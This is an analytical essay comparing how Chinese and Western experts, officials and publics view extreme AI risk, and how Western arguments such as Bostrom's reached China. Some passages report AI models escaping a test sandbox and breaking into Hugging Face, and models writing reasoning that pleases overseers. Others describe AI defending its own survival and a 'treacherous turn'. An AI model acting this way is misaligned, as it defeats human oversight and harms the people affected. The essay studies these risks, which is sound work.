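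Whether people expect artificial general intelligence seems to affect what they worry about. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5% of those who considered it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. If Chinese and Western researchers disagree about extinction, it might therefore be largely because they disagree about how soon, or whether, such AI will arrive.

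Zeng's centre also asked a Chinese sample about the pause letter. Only 27% supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but 91% wanted a framework for ethics, safety and governance to be compulsory for every large model used in public-facing services. Most respondents therefore wanted compulsory safety measures but did not support the pause.

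The researchers' answers also suggest that comparing elite Beijing students with ordinary American adults exaggerates the difference between the countries. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a government survey. The figure for the Beijing students, who were asked a slightly different question, was 7.5%, much closer to that of the researchers. In the United States, 73% of AI experts but only 23% of adults expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, according to Stanford HAI. That 50-point gap within one country is about as wide as the Ipsos gap between China and the United States. Students at Stanford and MIT would be a fairer comparison for the Beijing students.

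### What the answers can mean

The Chinese respondents to the Melbourne survey were not typical of the country either. Some 76% had a university degree, compared with 56% of the Americans. Only 10% were over 65, while census figures suggest 17%, and they were more likely than the general population to live in cities. Gillespie and colleagues found that age and education did not explain the differences between countries. This makes the optimism gap more credible, but no statistical adjustment can show what villagers who never join online survey panels think.

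Differences in how people answer surveys may also distort the results. People in some countries agree more readily with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which would inflate the Ipsos figure for China. But that habit would also make Chinese respondents more likely to say that AI makes them nervous, and fewer than half did so in 2025, compared with 52% worldwide. It also wouldn't explain the Melbourne results, in which Chinese respondents rated the benefits of AI higher than Americans did and the risks lower. A habit of speaking well of technology could still explain both sets of results. Anchoring vignettes, which are short scenarios that everyone rates, would help researchers check whether the groups use the rating scale differently.

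Survey answers about AI and jobs can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the Melbourne survey, job loss was the top or joint top concern in China. But in a University College London survey reported by the South China Morning Post (2026), fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job. Opinion may have changed in the year or more between the two surveys, but the difference is so large that the wording probably explains part of it. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that outsiders can easily mistake fear for optimism in a country where many people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who rushes to learn AI tools may be excited about them, or afraid of being replaced by a colleague who already uses them.

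Some respondents may also have given politically safe answers. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang cites the 69% figure in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) and warns against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value, because the state censors criticism. Corvino and Li admit that fear of repercussions was hard to rule out, since the students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. The two researchers considered only the questions about regulation and cooperation with the United States politically sensitive. If they are right, the answers on extinction are among the more trustworthy.

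Even if respondents answered honestly, their answers don't show whether they had considered the argument for AI risk. The 64% of students who disagreed that AI threatens the human race may have studied the argument and found it weak, or they may have been thinking of killer robots in films. Only 19% were neutral or unsure, which suggests rejection more than ignorance, but people often reject a claim without having heard the argument for it. Chinese respondents to the Melbourne survey rated their own knowledge of AI higher than Americans did (3.1 against 2.5 out of 5), so they don't seem to lack familiarity with the technology itself. Tsinghua students reported more familiarity with AI than Peking University students and were less inclined to believe that it would surpass human intelligence.

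People can know how to use AI without knowing the argument that it could escape human control, and none of these pollsters reports how many respondents knew that argument. To find out how much of the gap comes from unequal exposure to the argument and how much from different responses to it, pollsters would have to ask the same question about fear of extinction in both countries and report the answers separately for people who know the argument and people who don't.

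## Do experts and official documents in the two places name the same risks?

Chinese and American experts and officials mostly name the same risks. People in both countries have written about AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, systems that rapidly improve themselves, and loss of control. But the Americans write much more about loss of control, and Chinese regulators have aimed most of their rules at other dangers.

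### Two comparisons of texts

For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by senior scientists, officials and company leaders. They began their Chinese search with the usual term for artificial general intelligence, which led them to further search terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found that experts in both countries worried about artificial general intelligence, AI escaping control, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly becomes vastly more capable by improving itself.

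Some of the Chinese statements are as stark as those in English. Fang Binxing, the engineer often called the father of China's internet firewall, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend their own "right to survive". He thought this would be disastrous for humanity if they were willing to harm people to do so.

Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledge extreme risks and did not try to describe debates about how likely those risks are. Their search can show that Chinese experts have voiced a worry, but not how common it is, because it leaves out experts who dismissed it. For example, they quote the 2021 warning of catastrophe that Gao Wen co-wrote, but his calmer remarks from 2024 fell outside what they were looking for. They call the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk an "influential minority", but they did not count them.

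Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues worked more systematically in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the reports companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and labeled 430 passages by the risk or kind of governance they discussed.

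The team then rated how far the two countries agreed on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
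| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The two risks with strong overlap are fairly ordinary product faults. The team counted loss of control under dangerous capabilities, together with weapons, cyberattacks and mass persuasion, so the "moderate" rating for that category is a kind of average. Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human oversight, which they call "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S."

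Even when both sides name the same danger, they may classify it differently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute tied to the government, included hazardous chemicals in its safety tests of AI models, but listed them under "content security" alongside gambling and pornography. The Biden administration wanted to know how much more AI helps people build weapons than the internet already does. A model's refusal to answer is enough for someone worried about bad content, but someone worried about its capabilities will also want to know what it could do if it didn't refuse.

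The comparison is uneven because the American and Chinese passages came from different kinds of sources. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, compared with 12% of the American ones. Some apparent differences between the countries may therefore reflect differences between governments and companies. The documents are also old. Siddiqui and colleagues collected them five months before Chinese officials published the first version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which dealt explicitly with loss of control.

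### Three frameworks and a speech

The September 2024 framework says only that a power-seeking AI, which might become self-aware and compete with humans for control, cannot be ruled out. Version 2.0, from September 2025, sharpens the scenario by adding that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Version 2.0 also adds the principle of preventing loss of control. Version 3.0, from September 2026, calls for vigilance about recursive self-improvement, which is one way such a leap could happen.

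Over two years, the drafters came closer to describing the scenario that worries many Western researchers. However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as non-binding and finds that China's existing measures mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. For example, before releasing a chatbot to the public, a company must show that the chatbot upholds core socialist values and does not discriminate.

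Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a California law in force since January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the comparison is with a single state, though New York has passed a similar law. Still, the two countries' laws seem to differ more than their guidance does.

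Zhang and colleagues also point to China's national emergency plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor and prevent. They take this as a sign that the authorities seriously consider AI catastrophes. That may be right, but "AI security" could cover many things. The government's later guidelines for AI emergencies sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories.

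The highest-level statement came from Xi Jinping on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi called for systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The official English version, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), also includes a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The two translations differ on *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. ChinaTalk translates one phrase as "the safety baseline", while the official version has "the line of security".

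Xi's instruction to prevent loss of control makes it a matter for the top leadership, but in these passages he doesn't estimate how likely it is or mention extinction. Two months later, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of a different danger, that AI could pose an *immediate* risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). The first framework, by contrast, describes AI competing with humans for control as a future risk.

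### The Qiushi article

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, published an article on the dangers of an intelligence explosion. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, summarizes it as warning that in such an explosion AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which might be a spurt of progress rather than a self-reinforcing process. Under either translation, the article describes a threat to human survival.

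Two months earlier, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had issued a similar warning. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they thought automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act.

The Qiushi article may mark a shift in policy. Matt Sheehan says its language on existential risk is the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article also follows naturally from the three frameworks and Xi's speech. It came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. After the meeting, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese government's account of the meeting is short and adds little.

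The other reading is that this was a single article expressing the journal's own view. It did not call for AI development to slow down, and Qiushi also publishes very different pieces on AI. In May, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (roughly, "Accurately Grasping the Frontier and Competitive Landscape of AI Development"; Yu, 2026) opened with Xi's view that accelerating AI is a strategic question for China. Yu runs the institute that listed hazardous chemicals under content security. A July commentary was titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* (roughly, "Let Technology Always Be a Human Tool"; Wen, 2026).

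Later articles in other official outlets also favour the second reading. Ten days after the Qiushi article, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, wrote a front-page article on new threats to national security for the Central Party School's newspaper. Fu urged leaders to prepare for the worst, but the AI dangers Fu named, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), were deepfakes, cognitive manipulation and biased algorithms. Fu's remedy was more AI, used in a national network to detect threats. When an opinion writer in The New York Times predicted that China would soon panic about AI, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* dismissed the prediction as fiction and called the Chinese debate more "clear-eyed" than the American one.

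The evidence so far points more to a change in what official outlets will print than to a change in policy. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website had already linked loss of control to human survival after version 2.0 came out, so the wording was not entirely new, but this time it appeared in a more prominent outlet. If Xi or other leaders begin to speak of human survival, or if regulators require companies to test for an intelligence explosion, the case for a change in policy will be much stronger.

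### What scientists tell Chinese audiences

Chinese scientists had been discussing these risks in public for years before Qiushi did. The most detailed proposal is the "AI-45° Law" of Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute and one of China's most active centres of AI safety research. Zhou worked at IBM in the United States for over a decade, then led AI at the online retailer JD.com. He argues that AI's capabilities and its safety should advance equally, which would produce a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. He has often pointed out the imbalance between work on the two.

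The law is hard to apply because nobody has a unit that measures both safety and capability, and the angle of the line depends on the units. It also doesn't specify whether to slow capabilities down or speed safety up when safety lags behind capability, which is the question that divides campaigners for a pause from their opponents.

Zhou and colleagues paired the law with a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", a plan with three layers:

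1. Training makes a model behave roughly as its designers intend.
2. Other techniques let people intervene in the model and correct it more precisely.
3. The model examines its own actions and keeps improving its understanding of human values.

They thought OpenAI's o1, then a new model that reasoned at length before answering, had partly reached the third layer. Logogram finds the plan reasonable in outline but weak in detail. The plan puts quite similar training methods in different layers, and it lists research goals, such as understanding a model's internal workings, as if they were finished tools. The training of SafeWork-R1, a model that Zhou's laboratory presented as safe by design, also does not obviously differ from that of other models.

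The origin of the 45-degree line may support the diffusion explanation. Zhou introduced the line soon after METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, published an influential blog post with a similar graph, plotting dangerous capabilities against protective measures. Logogram suggests Zhou may have got the idea from that post. If so, a Western argument quickly reached one of China's leading laboratories, and Zhou, its director, turned it into a slogan for Chinese audiences.

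Other scientists use the same words as their Western colleagues but sometimes mean something milder. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of Chinese AI research, told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only once these matched human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. Zhang was complaining that neural networks behave unpredictably, not warning that machines would seize power. But Zhang has also used the stronger meaning, saying that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

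The term "existential risk" can also be used broadly. *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Zhang, 2024), a Chinese-language paper from Fudan University, names human extinction as a possible end point. For the present, though, it connects existential risk with social problems caused by algorithms and with effects on employment, which few English-speaking writers would call existential. A count of articles containing the Chinese term would therefore include some that are mostly about jobs.

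At least one scientist has used the Party's main newspaper to argue for slowing down, though this is a minority view. In February 2026, nine months before the Qiushi article, People's Daily (2026) printed an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said that training AI on people's feedback, the usual way of teaching it human values, would very likely fail with superintelligence. Zeng argued that it would be better to slow down slightly and build firm foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into a danger from which it could not recover. China Daily published the text in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose full headline ends "Better slow than sorry".

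### Do the experts "largely agree"?

The texts mostly support what Brian Tse of Concordia AI said in September 2026, that experts in the two countries "largely agree" and differ mainly in framing and ranking. Both document comparisons found the same dangers on both sides, and the hazardous chemicals are a good example of a difference in framing. The main complication is loss of control. Both sides name it, but American writers discussed it so much more in 2024 that "largely agree" seems too strong for that risk, at least then.

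Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, also supplied much of the evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues took government documents from two collections, one of which was Concordia AI's report on AI safety in China. Wasil and Durgin quote four Chinese scientists individually by name, and all four quotations come from a Concordia AI website that gathers Chinese views on AI safety. This doesn't make the quotations less genuine, but it means that the two comparisons and Tse's opinion are not three independent findings.

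Collections by campaign groups need even more caution. MIRI, an American research institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and its proposal would have little chance if China were unwilling to cooperate. The stated aim of its memo was to compile statements showing that Chinese leaders and experts want to coordinate, and every entry expresses either worry or willingness to cooperate. The memo includes a sentence in which Premier Li Qiang calls for a global governance framework without mentioning any danger. It quotes what Xi said about loss of control, but not the praise for open AI development that ChinaTalk noted in the same speech. It also omits Yu's article on AI as a strategic question, which had appeared in Qiushi two months earlier. A group that wanted to show that China was racing ahead could compile an equally accurate memo from the statements MIRI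 left out.

Joint statements by scientists have a similar limitation, because the people who sign them already agree. In April 2026 Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, met other experts in London and signed a statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that groups with limited technical skill might master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. The warning is unusually specific for a joint statement, and it shows that some prominent Chinese and Western scientists agree on timing as well as on the risks. But these four have been meeting since 2023, so they cannot be treated as representative of their colleagues at home.

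Even if the two lists matched completely, the two sides could still disagree about how likely the risks are. At an earlier meeting in the same series, in Beijing in 2024, the participants declared that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Someone who puts the chance at one in five and someone who puts it at one in a thousand could both sign that statement. Representative Don Beyer, one of the Americans in Wasil and Durgin's collection, argued that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity.

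The lists also give little information about timing. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI and Amodei would both list loss of control as a risk, but Huang has for years expected human-level AI in about 2045, while Amodei fears that AI agents could take over the internet within a year.

This agreement on a list of risks counts against the diffusion explanation for experts and officials. The people who drafted the frameworks, wrote for Qiushi or run Shanghai AI Laboratory plainly know the argument that AI could escape human control. If they treat that risk as less urgent than Amodei does, it isn't because they haven't heard the argument. The texts don't show whether their readers know it too, so the diffusion explanation could still hold for those readers.

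The authorities' instructions show more clearly how they rank the risks. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that in October 2026 China's State Council told provincial authorities to require an assessment of the risk to jobs before approving AI projects likely to cause major employment shocks. Four months earlier, Zhang and colleagues were still trying to persuade Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks.

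## How have Western arguments about AI risk reached Chinese readers?

Since at least 2014, news of Western warnings about AI has reached China within days, but far fewer people have encountered the reasoning behind them. For years that reasoning circulated mostly among scientists and scholars, some of whom advised the government. Technology media now bring it to more people, though these readers are still a small part of the Chinese public.

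### Books and headlines

In *机器人“进化”卡在哪？* (roughly, "Where Is Robot 'Evolution' Stuck?"), Science and Technology Daily (2014) reported on 25 June that the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned on American television eight days earlier that AI might become a real danger. The warning reminded the newspaper's writer of films in which robots rule the world.

The most influential book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, came out in English eight days after that article, according to the EA Forum's entry on the book. Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. People have the advantage of moving first, so he says they need to choose the machine's starting conditions well.

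The Chinese edition of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) appeared in 2015. Two later books, *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) and *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell (2019), also came out in Chinese the year after the original. Each delay was between three and eighteen months, which is too short to explain a difference that persists in 2026. Some people in Chinese technology heard of the books before the Chinese editions came out. In March 2015 Bill Gates told Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, that he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book, according to Wikipedia's article on *Superintelligence*.

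But a book can be on sale without readers taking in its argument. In July 2017 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a Beijing audience that organic humans would gradually come to an end. Less than two weeks later the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (Wenhui Bao, 2017) printed a public discussion in which an engineer asked the speaker, Yu Hai, about Harari's claim. Yu Hai disagreed, saying that machines have intelligence but no consciousness, so they can't understand why people love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. He also said that future humans would not let their own creation wipe them out.

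Yu Hai considered and rejected Harari's claim, but the objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument, which requires only a capable machine with the wrong goal, not a conscious one. By then, Chinese scholars had been rejecting Western ideas about machine minds for decades. *围绕“机器能否思维”的思想斗争* (roughly, "The Ideological Struggle over Whether Machines Can Think"), published in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, attacked "bourgeois" Western writers for claiming that machines could think.

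### From an English essay to a Chinese argument

Online essays reach Chinese readers much faster than books do. Typically, a technology account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, summarises the English text. News and finance sites then reprint the summary, and readers argue about it on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a scenario in which a race between the United States and China may end with AI wiping out humanity. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (jeanne_ and eeeee, 2025), by two bloggers, tracks the first days of Chinese coverage. The WeChat account AI Era (新智元) published a summary less than a day after the original appeared. The website Sina Finance and The Paper, a state-run news site, then carried the same article. Within a few days, a Zhihu thread about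 the scenario had more than 155,000 views.

Few Chinese readers used a full translation. The bloggers found only one, made by an AI model, with 105 views. Most people on Zhihu seemed to have read the English version, which opens in China without special software. Some dismissed it as "semi-science fiction", and others argued over how hard it would be to make such systems safe.

By September 2026 Chinese outlets were following the American debate almost daily. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about AI as an alien kind of mind. Four days later the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) posted a long, sympathetic summary, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026, roughly "OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm"). It explains that researchers may soon be unable to check a model's reasoning by reading its notes, because the model may learn to write what its overseers like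 to see. It also points out that Pachocki asks the industry to slow down, then insists that OpenAI must keep building stronger models.

The same day, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a passage from the report that gives their conclusion but little of their reasoning. Someone who read only this report, and not the other article, which gave the argument, would mainly learn that some Americans are frightened.

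### What Chinese articles keep and cut

Duff's study of 61 mainland Chinese sources provides the fullest evidence of what reaches Chinese readers. Each source discussed one of four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years.

| Essay | Main subject | Chinese articles | Likely total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | Keeping the American lead through a huge state project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
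| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks and others) | States deterring one another | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* | A race that may end in an AI takeover | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (Dario Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. AI-focused WeChat accounts with millions of followers produced the best of them, and large finance sites covered all four essays. There was little state-affiliated coverage, though The Paper covered *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Some of the attention was for reasons other than safety. *Situational Awareness* had a second wave of coverage about a year after publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money.

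Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay. AI Era even called Amodei "gentle and elegant", but its readers may not have known that his essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for sources on *AI 2027* and 18% for those on Amodei's essay.

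Some of the changes targeted specific references to China or the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singles out the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". AI Era's timeline of *AI 2027* left out every event involving China. Duff attributes such changes mostly to self-censorship, and partly to readers who care more about technology than about geopolitics.

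The cuts weaken some arguments more than others. Amodei's case that AI might escape control still holds without his paragraph on the Party. In *AI 2027*, though, people keep developing AI despite clear warning signs because the two countries are competing. AI Era's shortened timeline still ends with humans having only months left to control their future, but it gives no good reason why nobody stops. One Bilibili uploader cut a three-hour podcast about *AI 2027* to 46 minutes for the Chinese version, leaving out the section on misalignment as well as the one on China.

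Duff's numbers show that people who follow technology in China could read serious accounts of these arguments, at least from 2025. They don't show that readers were persuaded, because the 85% describes the writers. Nor do they show that the wider public had heard the arguments, since a million views in a country of 1.4 billion is fewer than one per thousand people, and some people will have viewed an article twice. The bloggers also noticed that several early articles said *AI 2027* had 76 pages when it has 71, so their writers had probably copied from one another, and the 61 articles don't represent 61 independent readings.

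Duff's study also didn't measure American coverage, so its figures can't show whether Chinese technology readers are worse informed than American ones. The Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* might look quite extensive compared with the coverage in Ohio's newspapers.

### How ideas reach regulators

Officials don't need WeChat to learn about foreign ideas. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, worked backwards from two Chinese regulations to the first newspaper articles that used their key terms. Sheehan describes a funnel with four layers:

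1. Events and conditions in the real world create a need for rules.
2. Xi Jinping's views and Party ideology shape how officials see the problem.
3. In a "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and company researchers propose solutions and try to weaken those they dislike.
4. Ministries and Party bodies write the regulation.

Sheehan adds that proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Foreign ideas mostly enter at the third layer, and deepfakes are the clearest example. The English word dates from late 2017. In August 2018 an article in Science and Technology Daily became the first in Chinese state media to mention deepfakes, and it was about an American military research project to detect them. In February 2019 a clip from a 1994 television series went viral after a user called "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's. Almost every early state-media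 article on deepfakes cited American research, and one used a video by the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan's employer.

American research helped Chinese officials understand deepfakes, but a Chinese scandal made the problem urgent. Two months after the clip, a legislative committee proposed a ban on faking a person's likeness with information technology. Chinese companies meanwhile persuaded regulators to replace the term "deepfakes" with the milder "deep synthesis". A full regulation under that name followed in November 2022.

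The other regulation, on recommendation algorithms, had mainly domestic origins. The Party objected to Toutiao, a news app that let software choose the headlines. A Chinese magazine article about delivery workers, which drew on research by Chinese sociologists, later led regulators to add protections for workers scheduled by algorithms.

Duff suggests that writers at AI Era and similar outlets may influence policymakers in the way Sheehan describes. This is plausible, but in both of Sheehan's cases the Party or the public already thought something had gone wrong inside China. There had been no loss-of-control incident comparable to the Face Change Bro case.

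Scientists seem to have mattered more than journalists in spreading arguments about loss of control. For years, when Chinese leaders called for AI to be "controllable", the context suggested they meant state control of the technology. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee asked that AI always remain under *human* control, as Sheehan recounts in the earlier article on Chinese views of AI safety. Xi's principles of October 2023 used nearly the same words. Between those two statements, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum where leading Chinese and Western scientists discussed AI safety. Gao Wen, who co-wrote a warning about AI in 2021, also had unusual access to China's leaders, having once lectured the Politburo on AI.

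In August 2024, Sheehan named a Chinese version of the British and American AI safety institutes as a strong signal to watch for. In February 2025, China launched a network that describes itself as their counterpart (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Officials were by then borrowing institutions as well as phrases, although a network of existing bodies may do much less than the British and American institutes.

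### Paperclips on a Party website

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 24 July, the website of the Party journal Qiushi published a commentary on the incident, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026; roughly, "Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"). The commentary appeared almost four months before the journal's article on an intelligence explosion.

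Zhong compares the models to a student who breaks out of the exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. To explain why they did it, Zhong uses Bostrom's best-known example. An AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would keep taking materials, land and energy until the Earth was lifeless and covered in paperclips. It would remove whatever was in the way of its task, without malice. Zhong concludes that checking every sentence an AI produces can't make it safe, since hundreds of small steps may add up to something its designers never imagined.

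This is a fair account of the argument, and somebody who had never heard of Bostrom could follow it.

Zhong then asks whether AI might really get out of control, and answers by citing three scientists and businessmen who made their names in the West. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of complete loss of control at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk thinks AI may surpass human intelligence by 2030 and could threaten humanity's survival. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replies that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with Hinton and Musk, writing that more and more people regard the risk as real. Zhong cites no Chinese scientist on this question, although People's Daily had printed Zeng Yi's detailed warning five months earlier.

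Chinese readers therefore encounter Western scepticism about AI risk as well as Western alarm. AI Era's article on *AI 2027* also ended with objections from two American critics. This makes it harder to separate unequal spread from real disagreement. A reader in Chengdu who finds LeCun more convincing than Hinton does disagree with Hinton, but learned both positions from the Western debate. Some Chinese calm about extinction may also have spread from the West.

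Zhong differs from the American campaigners on remedies. Zhong turns to Xi's speech of the same month, faults the European Union for regulating too strictly and the United States for caring too little about safety, and presents the break-in as proof of the American failing. Zhong wants guardrails, clear limits on what AI agents may do and records of what they have done, and rejects any retreat from developing AI. Amodei accepts much of the same argument but reaches the opposite conclusion about policy.

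### Borrowed or worked out independently?

If Chinese scientists had reached the same worries on their own, their concern would not depend on access to Western texts, and the unequal spread of ideas would explain less of the difference between Chinese and Western discussion. Huang Tiejun is the best test case because he has written about very capable AI for more than a decade.

On 7 January 2015, Huang asked in China Reading Weekly whether humans could build a "superbrain". According to Logogram's summary, he saw no fundamental obstacle to copying the human brain in hardware or simulating it, and thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. Such machines could run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He expected a superbrain to be less narrow-minded than people and to carry evolution further, but granted that it "remains to be seen" whether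 angels or devils would come.

The article appeared six months after Bostrom's book, so Huang could have known about it. But his route to superintelligence, building machines that imitate the brain, was his own research field, and his conclusion was nearly the opposite of Bostrom's. Huang clearly read widely in English, since the article ends with a line by Alan Turing rendered in classical Chinese. His later forecast for human-level AI, about 2045, also matches the date that the American futurist Ray Kurzweil had made famous for when machines would transform human life. Neither the quotation nor the date shows where Huang got his main idea. He may well have come up with it himself, since an engineer who thinks brains can be copied might naturally ask what a better copy would do.

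Three years later, Chinese scientists were debating the subject with one another. In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a prominent machine learning researcher, wrote in the China Computer Federation's magazine that researchers should not actively pursue artificial general intelligence, because of what it might do. Huang replied in the next issue that people could not settle for narrow AI and that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence.

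The paper Huang wrote in 2021 with Gao and five others is a different matter. Logogram thinks that its ideas "rhyme" with those of Western researchers. The Chinese text shows a much closer connection. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), whose English title is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the authors cite *Superintelligence* five times, in its English edition. They translate Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI that has grown strong enough stops obeying, as 背叛转折. They also take over Bostrom's four ways of giving an AI safe motives:

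- People write rules or goals directly into the AI.
- They train it to limit its own ambitions.
- They start with an agent that already has good motives and make it more capable.
- They set up a procedure by which the AI works out the right standards itself.

They use an example from the same book to show why writing goals directly is hard. An AI that must keep people smiling could simply stimulate their facial muscles.

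The paper's most quoted line, that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe, comes just before a call for the right "initial conditions" and a controlled explosion. Bostrom's summary of *Superintelligence* asks how to "engineer initial conditions" and achieve a "controlled detonation". Liu and colleagues cite no source there, but the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. Logogram complains that the paper recommends artificial evolution as a way to teach AI human values, then soon afterwards says that copying the evolution of those values is extremely difficult. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues were condensing Bostrom's long survey of methods and their drawbacks into a few lines.

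Western analysts often quote this paper as a sign that Chinese scientists share their fears, but some of the arguments they quote come from Bostrom. The paper is therefore not a second, independent argument for the risk. It is still evidence of what Huang and Gao took seriously, since they chose to put their names to it.

Citations show where a writer got an argument, but many texts have none. The next best evidence is shared details, especially arbitrary ones. People in Beijing and Oxford could independently conclude that smarter machines would be hard to control, so sharing that idea is weak evidence of borrowing. The argument doesn't require examples about smiles or paperclips, so writers who use them almost certainly encountered them elsewhere. Copied mistakes, such as the 76 pages, are even stronger evidence. Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line is stronger evidence than the general idea but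 weaker than the paperclips, because a diagonal is a fairly obvious way to draw two things growing equally.

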